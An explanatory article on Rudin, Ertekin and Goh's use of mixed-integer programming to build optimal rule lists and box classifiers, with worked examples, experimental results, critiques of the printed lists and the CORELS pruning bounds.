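# Rule lists and box classifiers built by integer programming: Cynthia Rudin's work with Şeyda Ertekin and Siong Thye Goh

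## Readable classifiers and the case for optimising them

A classifier sorts cases into classes. A bank might use one to sort loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. In machine learning, a program builds the classifier from training examples, which are past cases whose class is already known, and the classifier then predicts the class of new cases. Some classifiers, such as large neural networks, involve so much arithmetic that nobody can follow how they reach a prediction, while others are short enough to fit on an index card.

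Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, works on short, readable classifiers. Two of Rudin's papers use mixed-integer programming to build them, an optimisation method that can prove its answer is the best available. In *Learning Customized and Optimized Lists of Rules with Mathematical Programming*, Rudin and Ertekin (2018) put IF-THEN rules into the best order. In *Box Drawings for Learning with Imbalanced Data*, Goh and Rudin (2014) draw boxes around the examples of a rare class, such as the few fraudulent payments among many honest ones.

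### Rule lists and unions of boxes

A rule list is an ordered series of IF-THEN rules in which the first rule that applies makes the prediction. It closes with a default rule, an ELSE that applies to every case. Rudin and Ertekin's example predicts whether a hospital emergency room will be at capacity today:

| Position | IF | THEN | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | it is a Saturday in summer | at capacity | 15 of 20 |
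| 2 | the room was at capacity yesterday | at capacity | 30 of 35 |
| 3 | there is football on television | under capacity | 7 of 7 |
| 4 | there is ice or snow | at capacity | 40 of 43 |
| 5 | (default) | under capacity | 42 of 46 |

A rule captures an example when it is the first in the list that applies to it. The second rule captured 35 days and predicted 30 of them correctly. Its support, the number of days to which its IF part applies, may well be larger, because the first rule had already captured any summer Saturday that followed a full day. The whole list predicted 134 of 151 days correctly, or about 89 per cent.

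The other readable form is the union of boxes. A box sets a lower limit, an upper limit or both on some of the features, and a case lies inside the box only if it meets every limit. With two features, the box is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. One of Goh and Rudin's boxes picks out a type of window glass. It requires a refractive index above 1.5161, a magnesium reading above 3.3301 and an aluminium reading below 1.7897, sets limits on four more ingredients, and leaves sodium and iron unrestricted. A box drawing classifier predicts the rare class for any case inside at least one box. In logical terms, the classifier is an OR of ANDs, because a case must meet all the limits of at least one box.

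Reordering the rules can change what a list predicts, but not what a union predicts. Suppose the emergency room was full yesterday, and today is a Tuesday in November with football on television. The list above predicts "at capacity", because the rule about yesterday comes before the rule about football. Swapping those two rules would flip the prediction. The same Tuesday satisfies the middle part of the union "summer Saturday, OR full yesterday, OR ice and snow". Moving that part would not change the prediction, since all the parts predict the same class.

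A union is in effect a rule list in which every rule before the default makes the same prediction. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a specialised rule-list program called CORELS, accordingly treats ORs of ANDs of a given size as a subset of rule lists. Rule lists allow more freedom, but good ones are harder to search for because the order of the rules matters, and ten rules can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

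Rule lists and box classifiers are readable only when they are small. A person could in principle inspect a list of 200 rules, but in practice it is too long to follow, so Rudin's methods optimise for sparsity as well as accuracy by penalising each rule, condition or box in the model.

### Greedy splitting

Most people who want a readable classifier use a decision tree, which sorts each case by a series of yes/no questions and gives a prediction at the end of the branch, called a leaf. CART, published in 1984, is the usual choice in industry, and C5.0 is a later program of the same family. Both are greedy methods, which means they make the choice that looks best at each step and never revise it.

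To build a tree for the emergency room, a program of this kind starts with all the days in one group and tests every feature as a possible first question. It scores each feature by how well it separates full days from the rest, usually with information gain or the Gini index, and keeps the best one, such as "at capacity yesterday". It then splits each of the two resulting groups in the same way, and continues until every leaf holds days of only one class. Such a tree fits the training examples perfectly but is usually far too large, so the program then prunes, again greedily, the branches that classify too few examples correctly.

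A small invented case shows where this goes wrong. Eight examples have three yes/no features, A, B and C. An example is positive exactly when A and B differ. C matches the class in six of the eight examples.

| A | B | C | Class | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | positive | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | positive | 1 |
| no | yes | no | positive | 1 |
| no | no | yes | negative | 1 |
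| no | no | no | negative | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | negative | 2 |

Splitting on A leaves two positives and two negatives on each side, so A looks worthless, and so does B. Splitting on C leaves three of one class and one of the other on each side. The greedy method therefore puts C at the top and then has to split on A and B separately in each half, which produces six leaves. A tree that splits on A first and B second needs only four leaves and makes no errors either. Pruning can't fix this, because it removes branches from the bottom and leaves the top split in place. Rudin and Ertekin describe the general problem similarly, saying that a greedy method that makes a wrong choice at the top may use the rest of the tree to compensate for it.

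CART splits greedily because finding the best possible tree is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Greedy splitting is fast and can handle enormous datasets. Most older programs for building rule lists also used greedy methods.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a way of writing down a decision problem so that general-purpose software can search for the best solution. Chang (2012), in *Integer Optimization Methods for Machine Learning*, illustrates it with the task of picking 10 players for a team from a pool of 25. Each player gets a variable that equals 1 if the player is in the team and 0 if not. Requirements become linear constraints, which are inequalities that only add variables or multiply them by fixed numbers. "If player 3 is in, player 5 must be in too" becomes x5 ≥ x3. "At least one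 of players 7, 8 and 9" becomes x7 + x8 + x9 ≥ 1. The program maximises a linear objective, such as the team's total skill. It is called "integer" because the player variables must be whole numbers, and "mixed" because other variables may take fractional values.

Software that solves such problems is called a solver, and Gurobi and CPLEX are two commercial examples. The usual method is based on branch and bound, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a coach has 10 coins to hire players. Ana would add 10 points to the team and costs 6 coins, Ben would add 7 and costs 5, and Cleo would add 6 and costs 5. A greedy coach hires Ana, cannot afford anyone else, and stops at 10 points.

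The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easy. The best "team" is then Ana plus four-fifths of Ben, worth 15.6 points. No real team can be worth more than this, so 15.6 is an upper bound. Next the solver branches on Ben, the fractional player. If Ben is in the team, there is no money for Ana, and adding Cleo gives a real team worth 13. If Ben is out, the relaxed problem gives Ana plus four-fifths of Cleo, worth 14.8. The best real team so far is therefore worth 13, and no team can be worth more than 14.8. The difference of 1.8 points is called the optimality gap. The solver then branches further and finds that Ana and Cleo together cost 11 coins, which is too much, so the best team without Ben is Ana alone. The bound drops to 13 and the gap falls to zero, which demonstrates optimality, according to Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP)*.

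In a problem with thousands of variables, the solver saves time by using bounds. When the bound on a branch is no better than a solution it already has, it discards the whole branch without examining it. MIPs are also NP-hard, so the worst case can still take extremely long. Chang attributes the scarcity of MIPs in machine learning partly to a belief from the early 1970s that real problems could not be solved. That belief was out of date by 2012. Solvers work through a long series of linear problems without whole-number requirements. On the same machine, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 57,840 seconds to solve one standard test problem of this kind, and the 1999 version took 165 seconds.

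Integer programming suits classification because the quantity to minimise, the number of mistakes, is a whole number. Faster methods commonly replace that count with a smooth approximation. In *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, Ustun and Rudin (2014) used integer programming to avoid such approximations in another kind of readable classifier, the scoring system, where a doctor adds up a few small whole-number points.

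### The argument for exact optimisation

Rudin and Ertekin's first argument for the extra computation a MIP requires is that greedy methods give no bound on how far their solution is from the best one. A user of CART, for example, knows the tree's error rate but not whether a much better tree exists.

A poor result can therefore mean either that the form of the model is too simple for the data or that the algorithm missed a good model of that form. The two are easy to confuse, as the invented example shows. With two questions per case, a tree that asks about A and then B classifies all eight cases correctly. The greedy method, under the same limit, asks about C and then A, and makes two errors. A user who saw only the greedy tree might reasonably conclude that two questions are too few.

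An exact method can tell these causes apart. If a solver proves that even the best rule list of a given size predicts badly, the problem is the form of the model, and a better search would not help. If the best list predicts well where the greedy one did not, the problem was the search. This inference requires the solver to close the optimality gap, or at least narrow it. If the solver stops early with a wide gap, the user knows little more than after running CART. The proof also covers only errors on the training examples and only lists that can be built from the available rules. Even if short rule lists predict badly, another kind of readable model, such as a scoring system, might do well on the same data.

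Someone whose readable model has failed will probably turn to a black box, a model that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or a trade secret. Rudin and Ertekin hold that nobody should use a black box for predictions that affect a person's liberty or medical treatment unless it performs substantially better. The size of that gain is unknown until someone has found the best readable model. Angelino and colleagues aim to be able to say "with certainty and before resorting to black box methods" whether a transparent model exists.

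This argument is strong, but it applies less often than it may seem to. If an analyst trains CART and a random forest (a black box made of many trees) on the same data, and the CART tree is small and equally accurate, the analyst doesn't need a proof of optimality. Exact optimisation is worth the computation when the greedy model is less accurate than the black box, or matches it only by growing too large to read. It is also useful as a benchmark. Goh and Rudin call their exact method a "gold standard" and use it to judge a faster, approximate one.

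Rudin and Ertekin's second argument, which does not depend on proofs, is that a MIP gives the user more direct control. CART's settings govern how it splits and prunes, so the user cannot directly require, say, a false positive rate of at most 20 per cent. In a MIP, the user can add that requirement as a constraint. MIPs take longer to run and cannot handle huge datasets, but Rudin and Ertekin reply that datasets in healthcare and criminology are seldom huge and that an expert's time costs more than a computer's.

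Both arguments are part of Rudin's wider campaign against black-box models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin 2018, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2019) criticises building a black box and then a second model to explain it. The second model must sometimes disagree with the first, since otherwise the first would be unnecessary, and an explanation that is right 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Rudin suggested a legal rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The rule depends on someone being able to find that interpretable model, and the paper's list of technical challenges begins with building optimal rule lists, trees and similar models.

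Its main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences that had similar error rates to COMPAS. (All three rules predict arrest, so the list is also a union and its order makes no difference.) Rudin claims that a readable model need not be less accurate, but she limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features. She also says that no high-stakes problem has yet required a full black box. This is informative, but it is based on her personal experience in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, not on a survey.

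### From Ordered Rules for Classification to CORELS

The idea of ordering rules with a MIP predates both papers. In *Ordered Rules for Classification*, a working paper dated October 2011, Bertsimas, Chang and Rudin used one MIP to mine candidate rules and another to order them. They knew of no earlier use of mathematical programming to create rule lists. Allison Chang, then a doctoral student at MIT under Dimitris Bertsimas and Rudin, made this work the fourth chapter of her June 2012 thesis, the source of the team-selection example above. A conference version, *An integer optimization approach to associative classification* (Bertsimas, Chang and Rudin, 2012), followed that December. Goh and Rudin applied integer programming to box classifiers in 2014. Rudin and Ertekin then returned to rule lists with the same two-step design, and they credit Chang's thesis with "earlier closely related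 ideas".

Rudin and Ertekin's manuscript predates CORELS by about two years, although it was published later. It appeared in *Mathematical Programming Computation* on 1 December 2018, more than fifteen months after Angelino and colleagues presented CORELS at a conference in August 2017. The conference paper cites the manuscript as unpublished work of 2015, under an earlier title, *Learning Optimized Lists of Rules with Mathematical Programming*. The 2018 journal version of the longer account, *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), cites it under its final title as "Submitted, 2016". Both CORELS papers take some of their bounds from the manuscript, including the one that lets a search ignore rules with too little support. Rudin and Ertekin also name CORELS as direct follow-up work to their own paper, whose published text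 is a later revision that cites the CORELS papers of 2017 and 2018.

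## Choosing and ordering rules with an integer program

Rudin and Ertekin call their method Ordered Rule Lists, or ORL. It first mines about 30 to 1,300 candidate rules from the training examples, depending on the dataset, and then chooses some of these rules and orders them. Each step is a mixed-integer program (MIP) and can run without the other. A user with a small problem can skip the mining and give the ordering program every possible rule up to a certain length.

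### The ordering program

A MIP allows only linear expressions, and "the first rule that applies" isn't one, so Rudin and Ertekin had to build it from simpler parts. They start with m training examples and R candidate rules, including a default rule for each of the two classes.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Aᵢᵣ | 1 if rule r applies to example i, otherwise 0 | data |
| Mᵢᵣ | 1 if rule r applies to example i and predicts its class correctly, −1 if it applies and predicts wrongly, 0 if it does not apply | data |
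| πᵣ | height of rule r, from R at the top of the list to 1 at the bottom | solver |
| dᵢᵣ | 1 if rule r captures example i, otherwise 0 | solver |
| hᵢ | height of the rule that captures example i | solver |
| π̃ | height of the higher of the two default rules | solver |

The solver gives every candidate rule its own height. The higher default rule, at height π̃, applies to every example that reaches it, so rules below it never make a prediction. The solver therefore chooses and orders rules in a single decision, dropping a rule by placing it below that default.

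Three constraints tie the heights to the predictions:

(1) hᵢ ≥ Aᵢᵣπᵣ, for every example i and rule r

(2) hᵢ ≤ Aᵢᵣπᵣ + R(1 − dᵢᵣ), for every example i and rule r

(3) Σᵣ dᵢᵣ = 1, for every example i

Constraint (3) gives each example exactly one deciding rule. Constraint (1) keeps hᵢ at or above the height of every rule that applies to the example. Constraint (2) limits hᵢ only for the deciding rule, where dᵢᵣ is 1 and the last term vanishes, so hᵢ cannot exceed that rule's height. For all other rules, the extra R means the constraint has no effect, since no height is greater than R. If a lower rule decided while a higher one also applied, hᵢ would have to be at least the greater height and at most the smaller one, which is impossible. A rule that does not apply cannot decide either, because constraint (2) would force hᵢ down to zero while the default rules keep it above zero.

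The solver then maximises

(½m + ½ Σᵢ Σᵣ Mᵢᵣdᵢᵣ) + Cπ̃ − C₁ Σᵣ βᵣSᵣ

The bracket is the number of correct predictions. Its double sum adds 1 for each correct prediction and subtracts 1 for each error, giving twice the number correct minus m. Halving this and adding m/2 gives the number correct. The second term rewards placing the default rule high in the list, which makes the list shorter. In the third term, Sᵣ is the number of conditions in rule r, and βᵣ is 1 if the rule is above the default.

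Rudin and Ertekin add two constraints that allow every valid ordering of the rules but remove some of the fractional solutions that become possible when the solver drops the whole-number requirement. The relaxed problem is still loose. It allows every rule to have the same height, (R + 1)/2, and the solver can then credit nearly all of each example to whichever default rule classifies it correctly. With 100 candidate rules, the relaxed accuracy is at least 99 per cent on any dataset. The first upper bound is therefore close to 100 per cent even when every real list is poor, and the solver has to lower it.

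### Pricing rules and conditions

C is the number of correct predictions worth giving up to shorten the list by one rule. Removing a rule raises π̃ by 1, which adds C to the objective, as much as C more correct predictions would. C₁ is the corresponding number for removing one condition. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) describes the same weights as penalties, with each rule counting as C misclassifications and each condition as C₁. If C is 5 and C₁ is negligible, a rule improves the objective only if it adds more than five correct predictions.

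When C is below 1/R, the program does not trade training accuracy for a shorter list. Since π̃ is at most R, the reward Cπ̃ stays below 1, the value of one correct prediction, so length only breaks ties between equally accurate lists. This reasoning leaves out C₁, however, and the penalties for conditions can add up to more than the value of one correct prediction even when each is small.

### A worked solution: tic-tac-toe

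Rudin and Ertekin's worked example asks whether X has won a finished game of tic-tac-toe. The training data are 640 boards, about two-thirds of a public collection of 958, and the squares run from 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom. There are 13 candidate rules: the eight winning lines, three rules that predict "no win", and the two defaults. Both C and C₁ are 1/13. The solver returned this order:

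| Height | IF X holds squares | THEN |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7, 8, 9 | win |
| 12 | 2, 5, 8 | win |
| 11 | 1, 2, 3 | win |
| 10 | 3, 5, 7 | win |
| 9 | 4, 5, 6 | win |
| 8 | 3, 6, 9 | win |
| 7 | 1, 4, 7 | win |
| 6 | 1, 5, 9 | win |
| 5 | (default) | no win |
| 4 | 1, 7, 8 | no win |
| 3 | (default) | win |
| 2 | 3, 4 | no win |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | no win |

On the first board in the data, X holds squares 3, 5 and 7, and O holds 6 and 8. Three rules apply: the diagonal 3-5-7 at height 10, the "no win" default at height 5 and the "win" default at height 3. Constraint (1) requires h to be at least 10. If the "no win" default decided the prediction, constraint (2) would require h to be at most 5, so the solver has to set d to 1 for the diagonal and 0 for the other twelve rules, which makes h equal to 10. The diagonal's entry in M is 1, and the board adds ½ + ½ = 1 to the count of correct predictions.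 On another board, X holds 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9, which contain no line. Only the defaults apply, so h is 5 and the higher default gives the prediction, "no win".

The list classifies all 640 boards correctly. The higher default is at height 5, and the eight rules above it have three conditions each, so the objective is

640 + 5/13 − 24/13 = 638.54

C equals 1/R in this example rather than being below it, but it is still safe. The higher of the two defaults has a height of at least 2, so the reward for a short list varies by at most 11/13, which is less than one correct prediction. C₁ is not small enough to give the same guarantee, since the total penalty for the 24 conditions equals 1.85 correct predictions. This does no harm here, because dropping a line would reduce the penalties by only 4/13 and would misclassify every board that X won on that line alone. On a dataset where several long rules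 each correct very few examples, the same setting could produce a shorter but less accurate list.

All eight rules above the default predict a win, so the list is also a union of those rules, and their order doesn't matter. The order of the four idle rules at the bottom doesn't matter either, so 967,680 arrangements have the same objective value. The example tests whether the program can choose the right rules and leave out the misleading ones, but it hardly tests the ordering.

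### Mining the candidates

Rudin and Ertekin trimmed the set to these 13 rules for illustration. In their experiments, the mining step produced about 109 rules for tic-tac-toe.

The method looks for rules on a frontier. For a given support, the best rule for a class is the one whose IF part applies to the most examples of that class. Bertsimas and colleagues, who used the same idea, explain it with 20 shopping baskets. Suppose eight contain chips, and seven of those also contain guacamole, while eight contain cookies, and five of those also contain milk. "Chips, so guacamole" is the better rule because it has the same support and more correct cases. If instead ten baskets contained chips and only five of those contained guacamole, "cookies, so milk" would be better because it has as many correct cases with a smaller support. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule does better on one of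 these counts and at least as well on the other. Analysts rank rules by many measures, such as confidence, the share of a rule's support that it predicts correctly. Rudin and Ertekin list seven of these measures, and the frontier contains a top-scoring rule for each.

ORL mines each class separately so that both have enough rules. For the positive class, the solver builds the IF part of a rule by setting a variable αⱼ to 1 for each condition j in the rule. Constraints set another variable, aᵢ, to 1 if example i meets all of those conditions and to 0 otherwise. The program for a single class, numbered (29) in the paper, maximises the sum of aᵢ over the positive examples, subject to limits on the total support and the number of conditions.

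The printed version of (29) seems to set a minimum on support when it should set a maximum, as Bertsimas and colleagues' version does. With a minimum, the solver would favour the broadest rule available, since an empty IF part applies to every positive example, and would never trace the frontier.

A rule list needs rules that work well together, and these are not always the best ones individually. ORL therefore also keeps rules just behind the frontier, those that cover at least 95 per cent as many positive examples as the best rule under the same support limit. If the best rule with a support of at most 50 covers 40 positive examples, ORL keeps every rule within that limit that covers at least 38. To collect these rules, the program solves the same problem repeatedly. After each solution, it adds a constraint that any later rule must differ from the one just found by at least one added or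 removed condition. When no remaining rule reaches the threshold, the program changes the support limit and starts the search again.

Yu and colleagues object that some useful rules look poor on their own. A rule in a list only has to classify correctly the examples that earlier rules leave, but mining scores it on the whole dataset. An example in their paper, with eight items and five features, illustrates this. The shortest list that classifies all eight correctly is "A, so yes; otherwise B, so no; otherwise C, so yes; otherwise no". On its own, "B, so no" applies to three items and classifies two correctly. "Neither A nor C, so no" also applies to three and classifies all of them correctly, so a frontier search that allowed such negative conditions would discard "B, so no", even with the 95 per cent band. But once the first rule has captured its two items, "B, so no" makes no mistakes.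 ORL might still mine "B without A, so no" and use that instead, though that rule has an extra condition. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by building the rules while searching for the list.

### Customising the list

Rudin and Ertekin's main argument for using a MIP is that it gives the user direct control, and Yu and colleagues, who call the method slow, agree that it is easy to customise. Rudin and Ertekin demonstrate this control on 20 synthetic cases, ten positive and ten negative, with nine yes/no features. Feature f1 is rare among the positive cases and f9 is common, and the reverse holds for the negative cases. Each case supplies one candidate rule, made from the features it has, and the two default rules bring the total to 22. In each list below, all the rules before the default predict the same class and share one or two features. The table names the shared features once and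 puts the rest of each rule in brackets.

| Change to the program | List before | List after |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 10 for using f9 | f9 with (f8) or (f4, f6, f7) or (f3, f4, f6) → 1; else 0 (20 of 20 correct) | f1 and f2 with (f3, f7) or (f8) or (f4, f5) or (f6) or (f3, f4) → 0; else 1 (19 of 20) |
| Charge of 10 for having more than three rules | f9 with (f8) or (f4, f6, f7) or (f3, f4, f6) → 1; else 0 (20 of 20) | f9 with (f8) or (f3, f4, f6) → 1; else 0 (19 of 20) |
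| Each correct positive worth 5 instead of 1 | f9 with (f7, f8) or (f4, f6, f7) or (f4, f5, f8) or (f3, f4, f6) → 1; else 0 (19 of 20) | f1 and f2 with (f6) or (f8) or (f3, f7) or (f4, f5) or (f3, f4) → 0; else 1 (19 of 20) |

A hospital might want to penalize a feature that requires an expensive test. Penalizing f9 requires a 0/1 variable V, a constraint that forces V to 1 if any rule above the default uses f9, and a term that subtracts 10V from the objective. The new list avoids f9 but makes one fewer correct prediction. A penalty of 1.5 would have been enough, because the lost prediction and the extra rules and conditions together lower the objective by only 1.45.

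The demonstration also shows how much the resulting list depends on the candidate rules. All ten positive cases have f9 and no negative case does, so "IF f9 THEN 1, ELSE 0" would classify every case correctly with a single condition. That rule is not among the 22 candidates, and the best list the solver can build from them needs three rules and ten conditions before its default.

The penalty for a fourth rule works in much the same way, with a 0/1 variable that becomes 1 when the list has more than three rules, counting its default. The solver avoids the penalty by choosing a list that captures one fewer positive case.

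For the unequal costs, Rudin and Ertekin first removed two candidate rules so that no list could be perfect. The list before the change misses one positive case, and the list after it misses one negative case. At equal values both score 19, and the solver prefers the first because it is shorter. When a correct positive is worth 5, the first list scores 9 × 5 + 10 = 55 and the second scores 10 × 5 + 9 = 59. (The paper prints one rule of the second list twice. The second copy could never capture anything, so the table leaves it out.)

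All three demonstrations change the objective. None imposes a hard requirement, such as the false positive rate of at most 20 per cent that Rudin and Ertekin mention in their introduction. The formulation can express that requirement with a constraint that the sum of dᵢᵣ, over all negative examples and all rules that predict "positive", is at most a fifth of the number of negative examples. Rudin and Ertekin estimate that such additions take one or two lines of code.

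Their experiments on real data do not test multiple constraints because, they say, no easy comparison exists, since a decision-tree program may never produce a model that meets the constraints. This explains the lack of a comparison with CART, but not why they didn't run ORL alone. Such a run would have shown how much accuracy is lost on real data when a set of constraints is added, and whether the solver can still finish in a reasonable time. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a 2025 rule learner by Röber and colleagues that accepts linear constraints on fairness as well as penalties on rule length, and performs well on large datasets. However, its model adds up the contributions of many rules, so a reader can't stop at the first rule that applies.

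## What the guarantee of optimality covers, and what the tests found

When a solver closes the optimality gap on ORL's ordering program, it proves that no other choice and order of the candidate rules scores higher on the training examples. Rudin and Ertekin prove that, under certain conditions, the list is also optimal among lists built from any rules, not just the candidates. No solver can prove that the list will do best on new cases, so that is a matter for experiments.

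### Which rules a miner can skip

The number of possible IF parts grows exponentially with the number of features, so a solver can rarely consider them all. Theorem 1 shows which rules it can safely ignore. The theorem scores a list by its errors plus C for each rule, and lower is better. If a list contains a rule whose support is below C, deleting that rule lowers the score. The rule captured fewer than C examples, so the deletion adds fewer than C errors, even if the rule classified all of them correctly and the rules below it get them all wrong. The deletion also removes the rule's penalty of C, so the original list was not optimal. A miner that collects every rule with a support of at least C therefore finds every rule that an optimal list could use.

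This objective leaves out C₁, the penalty for each condition, but the proof still holds with C₁ included because deleting a rule also removes the penalties for its conditions. Other changes invalidate the proof. If each correct positive is worth 5 instead of 1, a rule that captures four positives can be worth 20, so the support threshold has to drop to C/5. If the user caps the false positive rate, the shorter list may exceed the cap and no longer be a valid alternative.

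Theorem 1 guaranteed almost nothing about the lists in the experiments. It requires every rule above the threshold, but ORL's miner keeps only the rules near its frontier. Rudin and Ertekin also set C below 1/R, which put the threshold below one example, so the theorem excluded only rules that apply to no training example. At most, these lists were the best that the solver could build from the mined rules.

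Learning theory gives a reason to expect such lists to do well on new data. For a fixed class of models, the bound on future error is lowest for the model with the fewest training errors. The bound also depends on how flexible the class is. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Rudin and Ertekin put it at the number of mined rules. On their housing data, they mined about 1,288 rules and trained on about 337 examples. The bound guarantees nothing in this case, because the dimension exceeds the number of examples.

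### Accuracy and length on real data

Rudin and Ertekin tested ORL on nine datasets of 306 to 3,240 examples against CART, C5.0, logistic regression, random forests, AdaBoost (which combines many small trees) and support vector machines (SVMs, which can draw curved boundaries between classes). They trained on two thirds of each dataset and tested on the remaining third, rotating the thirds. Mining the rules took between 53 seconds and three hours on average. They stopped the ordering step after 2 to 20 hours, depending on the dataset. The solver finished before the limit on some problems, including tic-tac-toe and nursery, but the paper gives no optimality gaps for the rest, so readers cannot tell which of those lists are optimal, even among lists built from the mined rules.

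The table gives average accuracy in per cent for eight of the datasets. The ninth, on youth crime, comes up below.

| Dataset | ORL, training | CART, training | ORL, test | CART, test | Best test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 98.24 | 95.61 | 95.31 | 95.16 | 95.90 (SVM) |
| Car evaluation | 98.06 | 96.44 | 96.53 | 95.78 | 98.96 (AdaBoost) |
| Credit approval | 90.05 | 89.36 | 86.52 | 84.99 | 87.75 (logistic regression) |
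| Haberman (cancer survival) | 80.39 | 76.80 | 74.51 | 71.24 | 74.51 (ORL) |
| Housing | 94.76 | 88.14 | 85.38 | 83.40 | 86.56 (random forest) |
| Mammography | 85.90 | 83.79 | 83.26 | 83.37 | 83.86 (logistic regression) |
| Nursery | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 (all) |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 92.07 | 100 | 89.45 | 100 (ORL) |

ORL was never significantly worse than the best method, and it beat CART on six of the eight datasets. Leaving out tic-tac-toe, its average lead over CART was 2.5 points on the training examples and 1.1 points on the test examples, so less than half of the lead carried over to new cases. Its lists were also longer than CART's trees, averaging 11.8 rules across eleven datasets, against 8.7 leaves for CART and 14.5 for C5.0. On the breast cancer dataset, ORL used 12.7 rules where CART used 5 leaves, and scored 0.15 points higher.

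The lists are this long partly because C and C₁ were set so low that the solver would usually add a rule to gain a single correct prediction. Rudin and Ertekin kept the same settings throughout so that nobody could attribute ORL's results to tuning. That is fair to the competing methods, but the tests don't show how accurate ORL is when the user asks for a very short list.

On tic-tac-toe, Rudin and Ertekin's showpiece, ORL found the eight winning lines in every fold and scored 100 per cent, against 98.33 for logistic regression, 91.97 for C5.0 and 89.45 for CART. Only CART was significantly worse (p = 0.041). C5.0's eight-point deficit was not significant at the 0.05 level because the test used only three differences, one per fold. Neither tree program found the pattern at any pruning setting that Rudin and Ertekin tried, and they present this as evidence of the danger of greedy methods.

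The tic-tac-toe result is weaker evidence for the solver than it looks, because ORL also had a more convenient form of model. One mined rule can test three squares at once, while a tree tests one square at a time and has to repeat its checks for the remaining lines in many branches. With the 13 candidate rules of the worked example, even a greedy method that always adds the most accurate rule on the remaining boards would succeed. Until it has captured every win, at least one rule for a winning line is never wrong on those boards, and after that the "no win" default is never wrong either. The experiments don't compare the solver with a greedy list built from the same mined rules, which would have been the right comparison.

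### Checking the printed lists

ORL has an explicit objective, so a reader can recompute the score of any list in the paper. The task for the Haberman data is to predict whether a breast cancer patient survives five years. Rudin and Ertekin print three lists for this data to show how a higher C shortens the model. The last two columns below give the number of correct predictions minus C times the number of rules.

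| C used | Rules | Conditions | Correct, of 204 | Score at C = 1/4 | Score at C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/R | 8 | 7 | 163 | 161 | 155 |
| 1/4 | 6 | 8 | 159 | 157.5 | 153 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 157 | 156 | 153 |

The longest list has the highest score at all three values of C. At C = 1/4, penalizing conditions widens its lead over the six-rule list, which has more conditions. At C = 1, the four-rule list would score higher only if C₁ were above 2/3, and in the main experiments C₁ was 1/R, or about 1/31 for this dataset. So if the three lists come from the same fold and the same candidates, and C₁ was small, neither of the shorter lists is optimal for its own value of C. The fold seems to be the same, since each list implies 152 survivors among the 204 patients. The two-hour limit on this dataset may have stopped the solver too early, but the paper gives no explanation.

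The youth crime list has a plainer fault, a rule that adds nothing to its accuracy. The list predicts whether young people raised in out-of-home care will commit a violent crime before the age of 21. It classifies 307 of 372 training cases correctly, while predicting "no crime" for everyone gets 302. Its fifth rule predicts "crime" for 12 youths, correctly for six of them. Without that rule, the same 12 would get the default prediction, "no crime", which would be correct for the other six. Deleting the rule would also remove three conditions, so the printed list cannot be optimal under any positive penalty for rules or conditions. This dataset had the longest time limit, 20 hours.

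The whole gain of five comes from the fourth rule, which predicts "crime" for youths who had been involved in violent crime, had sold drugs and were close to their fathers. It is right for eight of 11 youths. Rudin and Ertekin take the list to indicate that closeness to a father raises the chance of violent crime, but 11 people is a small sample for that conclusion.

### Discarding bad openings

A solver spends much of its time on lists that start badly, and Theorem 2 lets it rule out many of them at once. A list's score is at least the total errors its first few rules make on the examples they capture, plus C for each of those rules, because later rules can't undo those errors. If this minimum already exceeds the score of some complete list, no optimal list begins with those rules.

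In Rudin and Ertekin's tic-tac-toe example, the first rule of a bad opening captures 26 boards and classifies 14 correctly, and the second captures 22 and classifies 8 correctly. With 26 errors and C at 1/13, the opening scores 26.154, while the known list of nine rules makes no errors and scores 0.692. One extra constraint then removes all 39,916,800 orderings that start with those two rules. The first rule's 12 errors would have been enough to rule out the opening, and a constraint on that rule alone would remove twelve times as many orderings.

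Theorem 3 limits the length of the list. An optimal list can't have more rules than the score of any known list divided by C, because the penalty for its rules alone would then exceed that score. For tic-tac-toe the limit is nine rules, which is the length of the known list. The limit is much looser when the known list makes errors. On the Haberman data at C = 1, the eight-rule list has 41 errors and a score of 49, so the limit is 49 rules.

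Rudin and Ertekin used these bounds by hand, stopping the solver to look at its current solution and then restarting it. CORELS builds them into its own branch-and-bound search, which starts with an empty list and extends it one rule at a time, keeping the best complete list found so far. Suppose that list has ten errors and three rules, and each error or rule adds one point to the score, for a total of 13. An opening of two rules with 11 errors already scores 13, so CORELS drops it and every list that starts with it. Extending an opening that scores 12 can't beat the best list either, since one more rule would bring the score to at least 13.

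The most important of the bounds that Angelino and colleagues added concerns the order of rules. Three rules can open a list in six orders, but all six capture the same examples and leave the same ones for later rules, so CORELS keeps only the order with the fewest errors. Without this step, it could not solve most problems of a realistic size. Angelino and colleagues also tightened the support bound by counting only the examples that a rule captures after earlier rules have been applied, rather than all the examples it fits.

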